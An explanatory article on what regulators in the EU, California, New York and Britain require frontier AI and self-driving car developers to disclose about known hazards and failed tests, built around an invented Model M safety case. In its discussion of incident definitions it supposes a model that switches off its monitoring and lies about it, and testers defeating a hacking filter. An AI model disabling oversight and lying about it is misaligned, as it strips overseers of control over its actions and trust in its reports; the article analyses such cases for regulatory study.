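# What safety-case submissions to regulators must disclose about known hazards and failed tests

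## What is a safety case, and why do omissions matter?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as a reactor, a fighter jet or an AI model is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal start of the practice to 1965 in the British nuclear industry. Other industries adopted it after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies usually showed that their plants were safe by following design rules, and critics objected that this gave them little reason to work out how a plant might hurt people.

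Buhl, Sett and colleagues stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a safety case is an argument about outcomes. A list of good practices or a set of test results is not a safety case on its own. The developer has to explain why the results show that the system is safe enough, and the reader starts by assuming that they don't.

The developer writes the safety case. Someone else, inside or outside the company, reviews the argument, and then it goes to whoever decides whether to build, buy, license or release the system. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. British defence projects have more steps. A contractor usually writes the case, a project safety committee reviews a report of it, and an official with delegated responsibility for safety signs the report. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online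 safety guidance, allows for the conclusion that a system is not safe enough. If so, the "duty holder", usually someone in the front-line command, decides whether to use it anyway.

A safety case is the whole body of documents, but only a summary of it, the safety case report, goes through approval. The official who signs the report gets an executive summary, while a regulator gets more technical detail and references to the underlying documents. The developer can therefore omit a bad result either when assembling the safety case or when summarizing it.

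An omission is also harder to catch than a false statement. A regulator can check a false statement against the records or rerun the test, but with an omission there is no claim to check, and often only the developer knows that anything is missing.

### A five-line safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They sketch a case for an AI model using what researchers call an inability argument: the model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if someone tries to make it. Here is a very small case of that kind for an invented Model M.

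1. Claim: releasing Model M to the public does not pose an unacceptable risk of serious cyberattacks.
2. Argument: a model that is worse than an apprentice security tester at finding and exploiting software flaws cannot add much to that risk.
3. Supporting claim: Model M is worse than an apprentice at this, even with the tools an attacker would have.
4. Evidence: in the developer's test Model M solved 6 of 50 tasks, and apprentices solved 15 on average.
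5. Scope: the case covers the public version of Model M, for one year.

Real safety cases are far longer but have a similar structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. One of the template's low-level claims is that the model did not outscore a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of vulnerability tasks.

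Now suppose a second team at the same company had already tested Model M on the 50 tasks, giving it a standard debugging tool and ten attempts at each. Model M solved 22, but the developer leaves this result out of the safety case.

Line 4 is still true, but line 3 is false, because it covers a model with an attacker's tools, and Model M beats the apprentice when it has such tools. The reasoning in line 2 may be good, but it no longer applies to this model. Line 1 is therefore unsupported, though not necessarily false. Model M might still be safe to release, for instance because a filter blocks hacking requests, but the developer would need another argument, with its own evidence, to show that.

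Barrett and colleagues describe the same pattern in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. If a doubt about a claim remains after investigation, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

They also put numbers on how little slack there is. In a fragment with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one to reach 95% confidence in the whole. The simplest version of the calculation is multiplication: 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If confidence in a single component falls to 50%, the product drops to about 48%. (This assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A case with several separate lines of support would hold up better.)

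A regulator that reads only the five lines sees none of this. It could question whether an apprentice is the right comparison. It could even repeat the test exactly as line 4 describes it, and would probably get about 6 again.

Inability arguments seem especially exposed to omissions. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) tend to treat a model as safe because its developer found no problems at deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, with testing as one step among many. Their complaint is about engineering, but it also matters for disclosure, because the argument "we looked and found nothing dangerous" is only as reliable as the developer's account of everything it looked at and found.

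### Hazards, tests and doubts

A known hazard is a way the system could cause harm that someone in the developer's organisation has identified, whether or not anyone has fixed it. A hazard that only an engineer knows about still counts, even if the people writing the submission (whatever a developer gives a regulator to justify a system's safety) have never heard of it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), contractors must keep a hazard log, a running record of every accident sequence they have identified, with its causes and usually the state of any corrective action.

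A failed test is a test whose result weakens the claim of safety. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a high score is the bad result. Model M's solving only 6 tasks supported the safety case, while its solving 22 was a failed test, even though the model did well. In tests of safeguards, a high score supports the safety case, as when a filter blocks 99 of 100 harmful requests. "The model failed the evaluation" can therefore describe a result that supports the safety case or one that weakens it, and a rule that asked for "failed tests" without defining them might miss the result in which Model M solved 22 tasks.

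A low score on a dangerous-capability test can also give false reassurance. The tasks may have represented the real danger poorly, or the testers may not have drawn out what the model could do. Barrett and colleagues include both problems in a checklist for developers.

A void test is one that the developer abandoned or judged invalid, so its result does not count. A developer can have honest reasons for voiding a test, such as a server crash halfway through or a model that had seen the answers in training. But the developer usually decides whether a test is void, and can do so after seeing the score. A regulator could still learn something from Model M's 22 solved tasks even if, as its developer might say, ten attempts per task broke the test protocol.

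Counter-evidence is any evidence against a claim in the safety case. It includes failed tests, and the Ministry of Defence also lists incidents, accidents and changes in the operating environment as sources. Contractors must use engineering methods that can detect it, so they cannot run only tests that are certain to pass. The ministry notes that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so someone has to analyse each unexpected behaviour and decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence.

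A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in the safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, where the defeater is "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". A defeater can be a question that nobody has looked into yet, whereas counter-evidence is something somebody has found.

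*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack, and Model M's case is open to all of them:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false. Model M may in fact be better than an apprentice.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. The 6 solved tasks may mean little if the testers withheld ordinary tools.
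- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning. A thousand copies of a mediocre hacker, working at once, might add a lot of risk even if each is worse than an apprentice.

The hidden test comes close to confirming the rebutting doubt. An outsider could raise the undercutting doubt without any test, just by reading line 2.

Developers can often answer a defeater, and then the case stands. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, calls for developers to document both the search for defeaters and the answers as essential parts of the case. Gohar and colleagues warn that developers can game audits and project false confidence when they poorly document how they handle defeaters. They also argue that rejected arguments can be as informative to an auditor as accepted ones. That seems right, because if a developer considered the debugging tool and dismissed it for a bad reason, a regulator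 can spot the mistake as long as the reason is written down.

### Three legal duties

The law can impose three duties on a developer who knows about the 22 solved tasks. It can forbid false statements, forbid statements that mislead by omission, or impose a duty of candour, which means volunteering relevant facts, including unfavourable ones. The table applies each duty to Model M, assuming the hidden result is material, meaning important enough to change a reasonable reader's judgement of how safe the system is.

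| What the developer tells the regulator | Duty not to state falsehoods | Duty not to mislead by omission | Duty of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model M never solved more than 6 tasks" | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| "Model M solved 6 of 50 tasks", with no mention of the 22 | No breach | Breach, if readers would take 6 as a fair measure of its ability | Breach |
| Nothing about cyberattacks | No breach | Usually no breach | Breach |

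The middle row deserves the most attention because every word in it is true. Whether it misleads depends on what a reader would infer, and a developer could argue that it described the test conditions and promised nothing about others. That defence is much weaker if the same submission contains line 3, which refers to an attacker's tools. Line 3 may itself be a false statement, unless the developer sincerely believed that the second test was invalid.

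California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The word "misleading" plausibly covers the middle row of the table, though courts would have to decide how much of it. The ban covers much less of the bottom row because it applies only to statements. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would find it safer to say nothing.

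British defence contracts come closer to requiring full disclosure. Under the Ministry of Defence standard, a reader must be able to start from the safety case report and reach any counter-evidence that the contractor has identified. Older UK government guidance (2007) states more directly that the report should list any counter-evidence that may invalidate the safety case and describe what the project did about it. The standard binds contractors because their contracts include it, so a regulator elsewhere could not assume that it applies.

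A duty of candour can also be narrow. The Illinois frontier AI act requires developers to report a critical safety incident, without being asked, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But a bad score in a laboratory test would not ordinarily be an incident, so this duty would probably not require disclosure of the 22 solved tasks.

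### Where frontier AI stands

As of December 2026, no frontier AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a safety case. Tam's survey in *United States* covers safety frameworks, incident reports and audits but mentions no such requirement. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the federal bills have not become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have chosen to mention safety cases in their safety policies.

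Developers do file other documents that serve much the same purpose. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office, the regulator, a Model Report before they put one of their most advanced models on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report covers the identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the underlying law in other ways.

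In California, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Under this approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies get powers to check.

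These filings can contain the same evidence as a safety case without the same argument. Large developers' transparency reports must include the results of risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators. A company meets this requirement if it already publishes that information in a model card, the document that usually accompanies a new model. In the example, California could receive line 4 without line 3. The missing test would then be harder to notice, because line 3 mentions an attacker's tools and a careful reader would think to ask whether anyone had tested Model M with them.

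## What must frontier AI developers tell regulators today?

A developer's disclosure duties depend mostly on whether it has signed the EU's code of practice. If it has, the developer of Model M would almost certainly have to tell the AI Office that the model solved 22 of the 50 hacking tasks. In California, it could probably choose not to disclose that test, as long as nothing it did say was misleading. New York's law will work much the same way when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

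Each regime has its own rules on which hazards count, which test results developers must hand over, whether they can be punished for omissions, when they must update a filing and what they may redact.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models). According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. The safety and security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how a company can meet these duties.

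The chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Model M's hazard is on this list. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, taking into account incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). A hazard that could hurt only a few people usually falls outside the code, even if the developer knows about it well.

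A signatory describes in its Model Report how it looked for systemic risks and which ones it found. The code doesn't expressly require the company to list the hazards it considered and dismissed, or to explain why it dismissed them.

Measure 7.2 contains the part that most resembles a safety case. The signatory must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including what safety margins it allowed. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

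The same measure requires the signatory to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to defeaters. For Model M, an honest developer might write that the justification fails if users can connect the model to standard debugging tools. But users can already do that, and the second team's result shows what happens when they do. The developer would have to either leave out an obvious condition or include it and invite the AI Office to ask whether anyone had tested it.

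#### Test results

Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so a developer may not run several tests and report only the one it likes. For each evaluation, the signatory must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. It must also show how scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where those apply. Model M scored 6 and 22 on the same tasks in two settings, so a Model Report with only the 6 would lack both a result and a comparison.

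A company could still dispute what counts as "relevant". For example, it might argue that a score is meaningless because it voided the test after ten attempts per task broke the protocol. The code has no specific rule on void tests. This argument looks weak, because the code defines elicitation in terms of the full range of abilities that someone could probably get out of the model, and it requires a safety margin for tests that drew out too little. But the signatory first decides what is relevant, and the AI Office doesn't see what the signatory excluded.

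Measure 10.1 partly addresses this problem. Signatories must keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conduct under the chapter, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must give it to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, which plausibly include a decision to void a test that would otherwise have changed the conclusion. But the company might reply that the second team's work was an experiment outside the chapter, so the rule might not cover it.

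The signatory must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results for themselves. Five samples can easily miss infrequent behavior. If a model does something alarming in 5% of its attempts, such as attacking a computer outside the test, the chance that five random samples include at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance.

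To address this, the code lets the AI Office ask for a larger random sample and requires the signatory to hand over particular records that materially inform the understanding of a risk, whether or not they are in the sample. A developer that had noticed the attack on the outside computer would therefore have to disclose it even if the sample missed it. Neither rule helps with Model M's missing test, because the samples come from the evaluations that the signatory has treated as relevant.

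Measure 7.3 also requires the signatory to describe every safety mitigation, explain why it is robust enough, and state its limitations. The code gives one example of a limitation, which is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. If testers have repeatedly defeated a filter, that is a more obvious limitation. The signatory must also compare the risk with its mitigations in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows the AI Office how much of the claimed safety depends on the mitigations. Model M's developer would need to make that comparison if it fell back on arguing that a filter blocks hacking requests.

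Unfavorable findings from outside the company are somewhat harder to leave out. Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from the independent evaluators who took part in testing, and a company that used no such evaluators must justify that. However, the requirement is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, and evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. A restrictive contract between developer and evaluator could therefore still keep an unfavorable report out.

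#### Updates and redactions

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Measure 7.6 gives examples: one of the conditions stated under Measure 7.2 has been met, the model has gained new tools or abilities, or a serious incident or near miss has occurred. Either can involve "a similar model", so an incident or near miss with a competitor's model may oblige a company to revise its own report. A failed test after release would also be grounds for an update if it suggested that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

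The company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and it then has five business days to give the AI Office access. The five days start only once the update has gone through the required internal approvals, so a slow approval process delays disclosure. If the company deliberately changes the model, however, it must complete the new assessment and the update before the change goes on the market.

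Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip this if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being as safe as an earlier model.

Companies don't report near misses separately. The AI Office learns of them if they undermine the justification for the model, or as data in the report of a connected serious incident. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the code allows extra time only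 in exceptional circumstances.

The redaction rule in Measure 7.7 is the strictest discussed here. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. They cannot redact trade secrets, because EU law already obliges the AI Office to keep them confidential. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail, to the extent their size makes this necessary.

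The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and information on wider changes in the risk landscape, but not the test results under Measure 7.3. The public could therefore be using a model for about three weeks while the regulator has the argument for its safety but little of the evidence.

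Signatories tell the public much less. They publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose release would weaken their safeguards.

### What the AI Act itself requires

Signing the code is optional, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law. The binding duties are in the AI Act. They apply whether or not a company signs the code, and they are far less specific about disclosure than the code is.

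Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty to volunteer information is clearest for incidents, since a company can document a test thoroughly without sending the result to anyone.

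A company that refuses to sign the code still faces scrutiny. *Article 55* requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, but it doesn't list the results that the company must include. For such a company, the Model Report's detailed requirements are therefore a useful benchmark but not, strictly, a legal obligation.

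Article 91 lets the Commission request a company's documentation under the Act and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance (SpringLex, 2024). Each request must specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The company must then supply the information.

How much a request for information reveals depends on its wording. If the AI Office asked for "the results of your cybersecurity evaluations", Model M's developer could argue that a void test has no result. The AI Office could rule out that argument by asking for every attempt at a hacking task by any version of the model, including attempts that the company later excluded. It can ask for this without already knowing of any excluded attempts.

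In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Some covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 still obliges recipients to answer.

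#### Fines for incomplete information

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine negligent as well as intentional violations, which include infringing the Act, failing to comply with a request under Article 91, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

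The word "incomplete" matters most for omissions, because an answer can be incomplete even if every sentence is accurate and it leaves no false impression. If the AI Office asked for all of Model M's hacking results and the developer sent only the 6, the Commission would not need to show that anyone was misled.

It is less clear that the same words cover an incomplete Model Report. They appear in the same clause as Article 91 requests, and the Commission's own non-binding summary of the article refers to failing to "properly provide requested information". On that reading, a company that left the 22 out of its Model Report would not have breached this clause, because the report wasn't an answer to a request. The Commission could instead try to show that the company had infringed Article 55 by assessing its risks badly. Or it could request information about the same tests, and the company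 would then have to disclose the result or risk a fine for hiding it. A court might read the clause more broadly, in which case the Commission would need neither step.

Signing the code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice, but it doesn't specify whether a signatory that broke its commitments should pay more than a company that made none.

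Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on what companies send. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to extend to every level that the company gives its own employees. Any observations that a company submits must be "correct, complete and not misleading", but this broad duty applies only once a case has reached preliminary findings, when the Commission already believes something is wrong. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete information.

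These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement is not due until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### California's SB 53

California requires less detail, and developers must publish much of what it requires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its reporting duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million.

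The law defines the relevant hazards, "catastrophic risks", as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

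Under this last condition, an attack on a power grid would probably not fit the definition if a criminal directed Model M through each step, however great the damage, because a human would be supervising. The attack could fit if the criminal gave the model a target and left it to work alone. Line 1 of the safety case, about "serious cyberattacks", therefore covers hazards that SB 53 doesn't. The EU code doesn't have this gap, because its cyber risk includes lowering the barriers for human attackers.

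#### Summaries of assessments

A developer owes a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. A large developer has to summarize in it the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its own frontier AI framework, and their results. (The framework is a published document describing how the company handles such risks.)

A developer could omit the 22 solved tasks in two ways. First, the law requires only a summary, and the developer could claim that "Model M performed below our risk threshold" was a fair one. Second, the duty covers only assessments under the framework, which the developer writes. If the second team was a product group trying out a debugging tool, its test may not have been part of the framework. This second excuse would be much harder to use if the framework promised to test models with the tools an attacker would have, and breaking that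 promise would itself violate the law.

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This duty isn't limited to assessments under the framework, but it covers only risk from internal use, so the summaries would not ordinarily include a test of what outside attackers could do with Model M.

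SB 53 imposes no general duty on developers to update a transparency report when they discover a problem after release. If the second team ran its test a month after launch, the developer could wait until its next model or substantial modification to report the result, and even then that report would cover the new version.

#### Misleading statements and good faith

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't mention omissions, so leaving out the 22 solved tasks violates it only if the omission makes a statement misleading.

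An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If the employee who wrote the transparency report sincerely believed that ten attempts per task invalidated the second test, that might establish good faith. But the belief would be reasonable only if a competent tester could have shared it, which seems doubtful when real attackers can try as often as they like. The exception is more useful to a developer whose writers had never heard of the second test, though a court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish a safety claim without asking the company's own teams what they had found.

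A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The redaction rule is fairly good because it lets readers see that something is missing. But a developer rarely needs to redact a summary, because it can leave a result out when writing one. It then has nothing to mark, justify or retain under this rule.

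#### Why most failed tests are not incidents

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or modification, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. It also includes death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Laboratory tests almost never hurt anyone, so they will almost never meet any of these conditions.

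The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. But the behaviour must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Here is how some bad results for Model M would come out:

- The model solves 22 hacking tasks. It has hurt nobody and deceived nobody, so there is no incident to report.
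- Testers get past the filter for hacking requests in 60 of 100 attempts. This is a serious failure of a safeguard, but again there is no incident.
- In a test designed to tempt the model into switching off its monitoring, it does so and lies about it. This is the behaviour that the law describes, but the exclusion for evaluations applies.
- In an ordinary programming test, the model switches off its monitoring and lies about it. Nobody designed the test to produce this, so the developer may have to report it, if the behaviour also shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

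The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Researchers run deception tests to provoke deception, so without the exclusion, a company that ran many of them would have to file many incident reports and would look worse than a company that ran none. But it also means that the tests best suited to revealing a dangerous tendency don't trigger a report. Their results can still reach the public through the summaries in the transparency report, though the company has room to choose which results to include.

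Corrections are optional too. A developer that learns more about an incident after filing its report "may" file an amended one.

#### Penalties

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to publish or transmit a compliant document. A document that omits a result that belonged in a required summary may not be compliant, so the state may be able to pursue the omission even if it misled nobody.

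A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, and publicity might hurt more than the penalty, but the sum alone is unlikely to persuade a large developer to disclose a result that could delay a release. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section names only large ones.

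### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), replaced the original article with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word.

According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the 2025 bill prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents about safety protocols and incidents. The final text drops the ban on omissions. It prohibits only "a materially false or misleading statement" and adds California's good-faith exception. Some published summaries, including one in the National Law Review, describe the earlier version, so a developer that relied on them would think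 the law stricter on this point than it is.

The deletion matters, though perhaps less than it seems. The old wording banned an omission only if it was materially misleading and the developer made it knowingly. The state could have cited the omission of the 22 solved tasks directly. Under the final wording, it must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. But the final ban is wider in one respect, because it drops "knowingly". A careless falsehood can now break the law, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable.

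The definition of an incident narrowed at the same time. The earlier version counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident, according to the National Law Review. A safeguard that failed in testing might have qualified. The final act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception, so most failed tests fall outside this definition too.

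The definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of the transparency report and the redaction rules also match California's. The differences are mostly in timing and supervision:

- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company can't delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion.
- A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risks. California's text lacks those words.
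- If a developer wants to submit its summaries of internal-use risk on a schedule other than every three months, the regulator has to agree. In California the developer specifies the schedule.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

#### What the regulator can add

New York's act also creates an office with the power to make rules within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they will help safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

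This power could matter more than the deleted word. The office could plausibly require large developers to list every dangerous-capability test run before release, including voided tests and the reason each was voided. A developer that then left out the 22 solved tasks would have failed to transmit a compliant document, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty without showing that any statement was misleading. A developer might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond what the legislature intended, and the act's closeness to California's text would support that argument. But the act contemplates reporting beyond its own list, and SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over what developers disclose about tests.

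Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years or when the information changes materially. The items the act lists are administrative (names, addresses, major owners and contacts). The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", which might give the office another way to ask about safety. Failing to file it, or to correct false information in it, can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

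### The regimes side by side

The table gives the rules for large developers. For the EU it separates the voluntary code from the AI Act where they differ.

| | EU | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Code voluntary; AI Act binding, with enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Hazards | Systemic risks, including four named ones | Catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes | Same as California |
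| Test results | Code: all relevant results, with random samples. Act: documentation, and answers to requests | Summaries of results from assessments under the developer's own framework | Same as California, plus anything the regulator adds by rule |
| Omissions | Fines for incomplete answers to requests; less clear for an incomplete Model Report | Punishable if they make a statement misleading or a required document non-compliant | Same as California; the final text dropped the express ban |
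| Updates | Code: when the justification is materially undermined, and usually every six months for the most capable models | At each new or substantially modified model; every three months for internal-use risk, unless the developer sets another schedule | Same as California, but the regulator must agree to another schedule |
| Deadline for incidents | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Act: without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
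| Redactions | Code: none in the Model Report, except under national security laws | Published documents: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

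## What do older safety regimes require applicants to disclose?

Where the AI rules of the EU, California and New York punish omissions, they do so with fines and civil penalties. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows prison sentences of up to five years for withholding required safety information, and up to 14 years if a related crash kills or seriously injures someone.

The Act is recent, but its disclosure offences resemble those in older safety laws. They are based on *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Great Britain. Before proposing the offences, the commissions studied the criminal law on aviation, nuclear power and medicines. The Act applies the same approach to self-driving cars, an AI product.

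A company that wants its car to count legally as self-driving applies to the Secretary of State for Transport for authorisation. If it succeeds, it becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the car drives. A company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board needs an operator's licence. The Act calls both kinds of company "regulated bodies".

### Section 24, step by step

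Suppose a company applies to have a car authorised for use by day and night. In testing, the car detected pedestrians and cyclists every time in daylight. At night it failed two tests, one with a pedestrian and one with a cyclist. (The two failures come from an example in the joint report.)

Section 24 of the Act contains three offences. The first is giving the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way that is relevant to safety. It applies to applicants and to companies that already have an authorisation. If the company wrote that its car "reliably detects pedestrians", it would probably commit this offence, and the prosecution wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

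The second offence is failing to provide safety-relevant information that a regulatory requirement or an official "information notice" obliges the company to provide.

The third is destroying, suppressing or altering such information, or causing or permitting someone else to do so, intending to keep accurate information from the Secretary of State. "Any person" can commit it, including a junior engineer who deletes the night-time results.

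Information is relevant to safety if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel while it is driving itself. This is close to the definition of "material" used so far, except that the Act sets no minimum size for the effect. The company's own opinion of a test doesn't decide whether the results are relevant. If the company had voided the night tests because of a faulty street lamp, a court would ask whether a reasonable observer who saw the results would still judge the car less safe. The observer probably would, because real streets have faulty lamps.

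Some companies told the Law Commissions that "safety-relevant" was too vague a basis for a crime. The commissions agreed that regulators should publish guidance, but kept the general wording because any list in a statute would soon be out of date.

A company accused of the first or second offence has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. This defence does not apply to suppression, which already requires intent. Several industry members wanted the prosecution to have to prove knowledge or intent for the first two offences as well. Others wanted the rule in British medicines law, under which the prosecution must disprove diligence once the defendant has produced some evidence of it. The commissions refused because only the company knows what precautions it took.

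California's good-faith exception didn't make clear what happens when the people writing a filing didn't know about a failed test. Under section 24, their ignorance excuses the company only if it can show that it had a reasonable system for finding out what its own testers knew.

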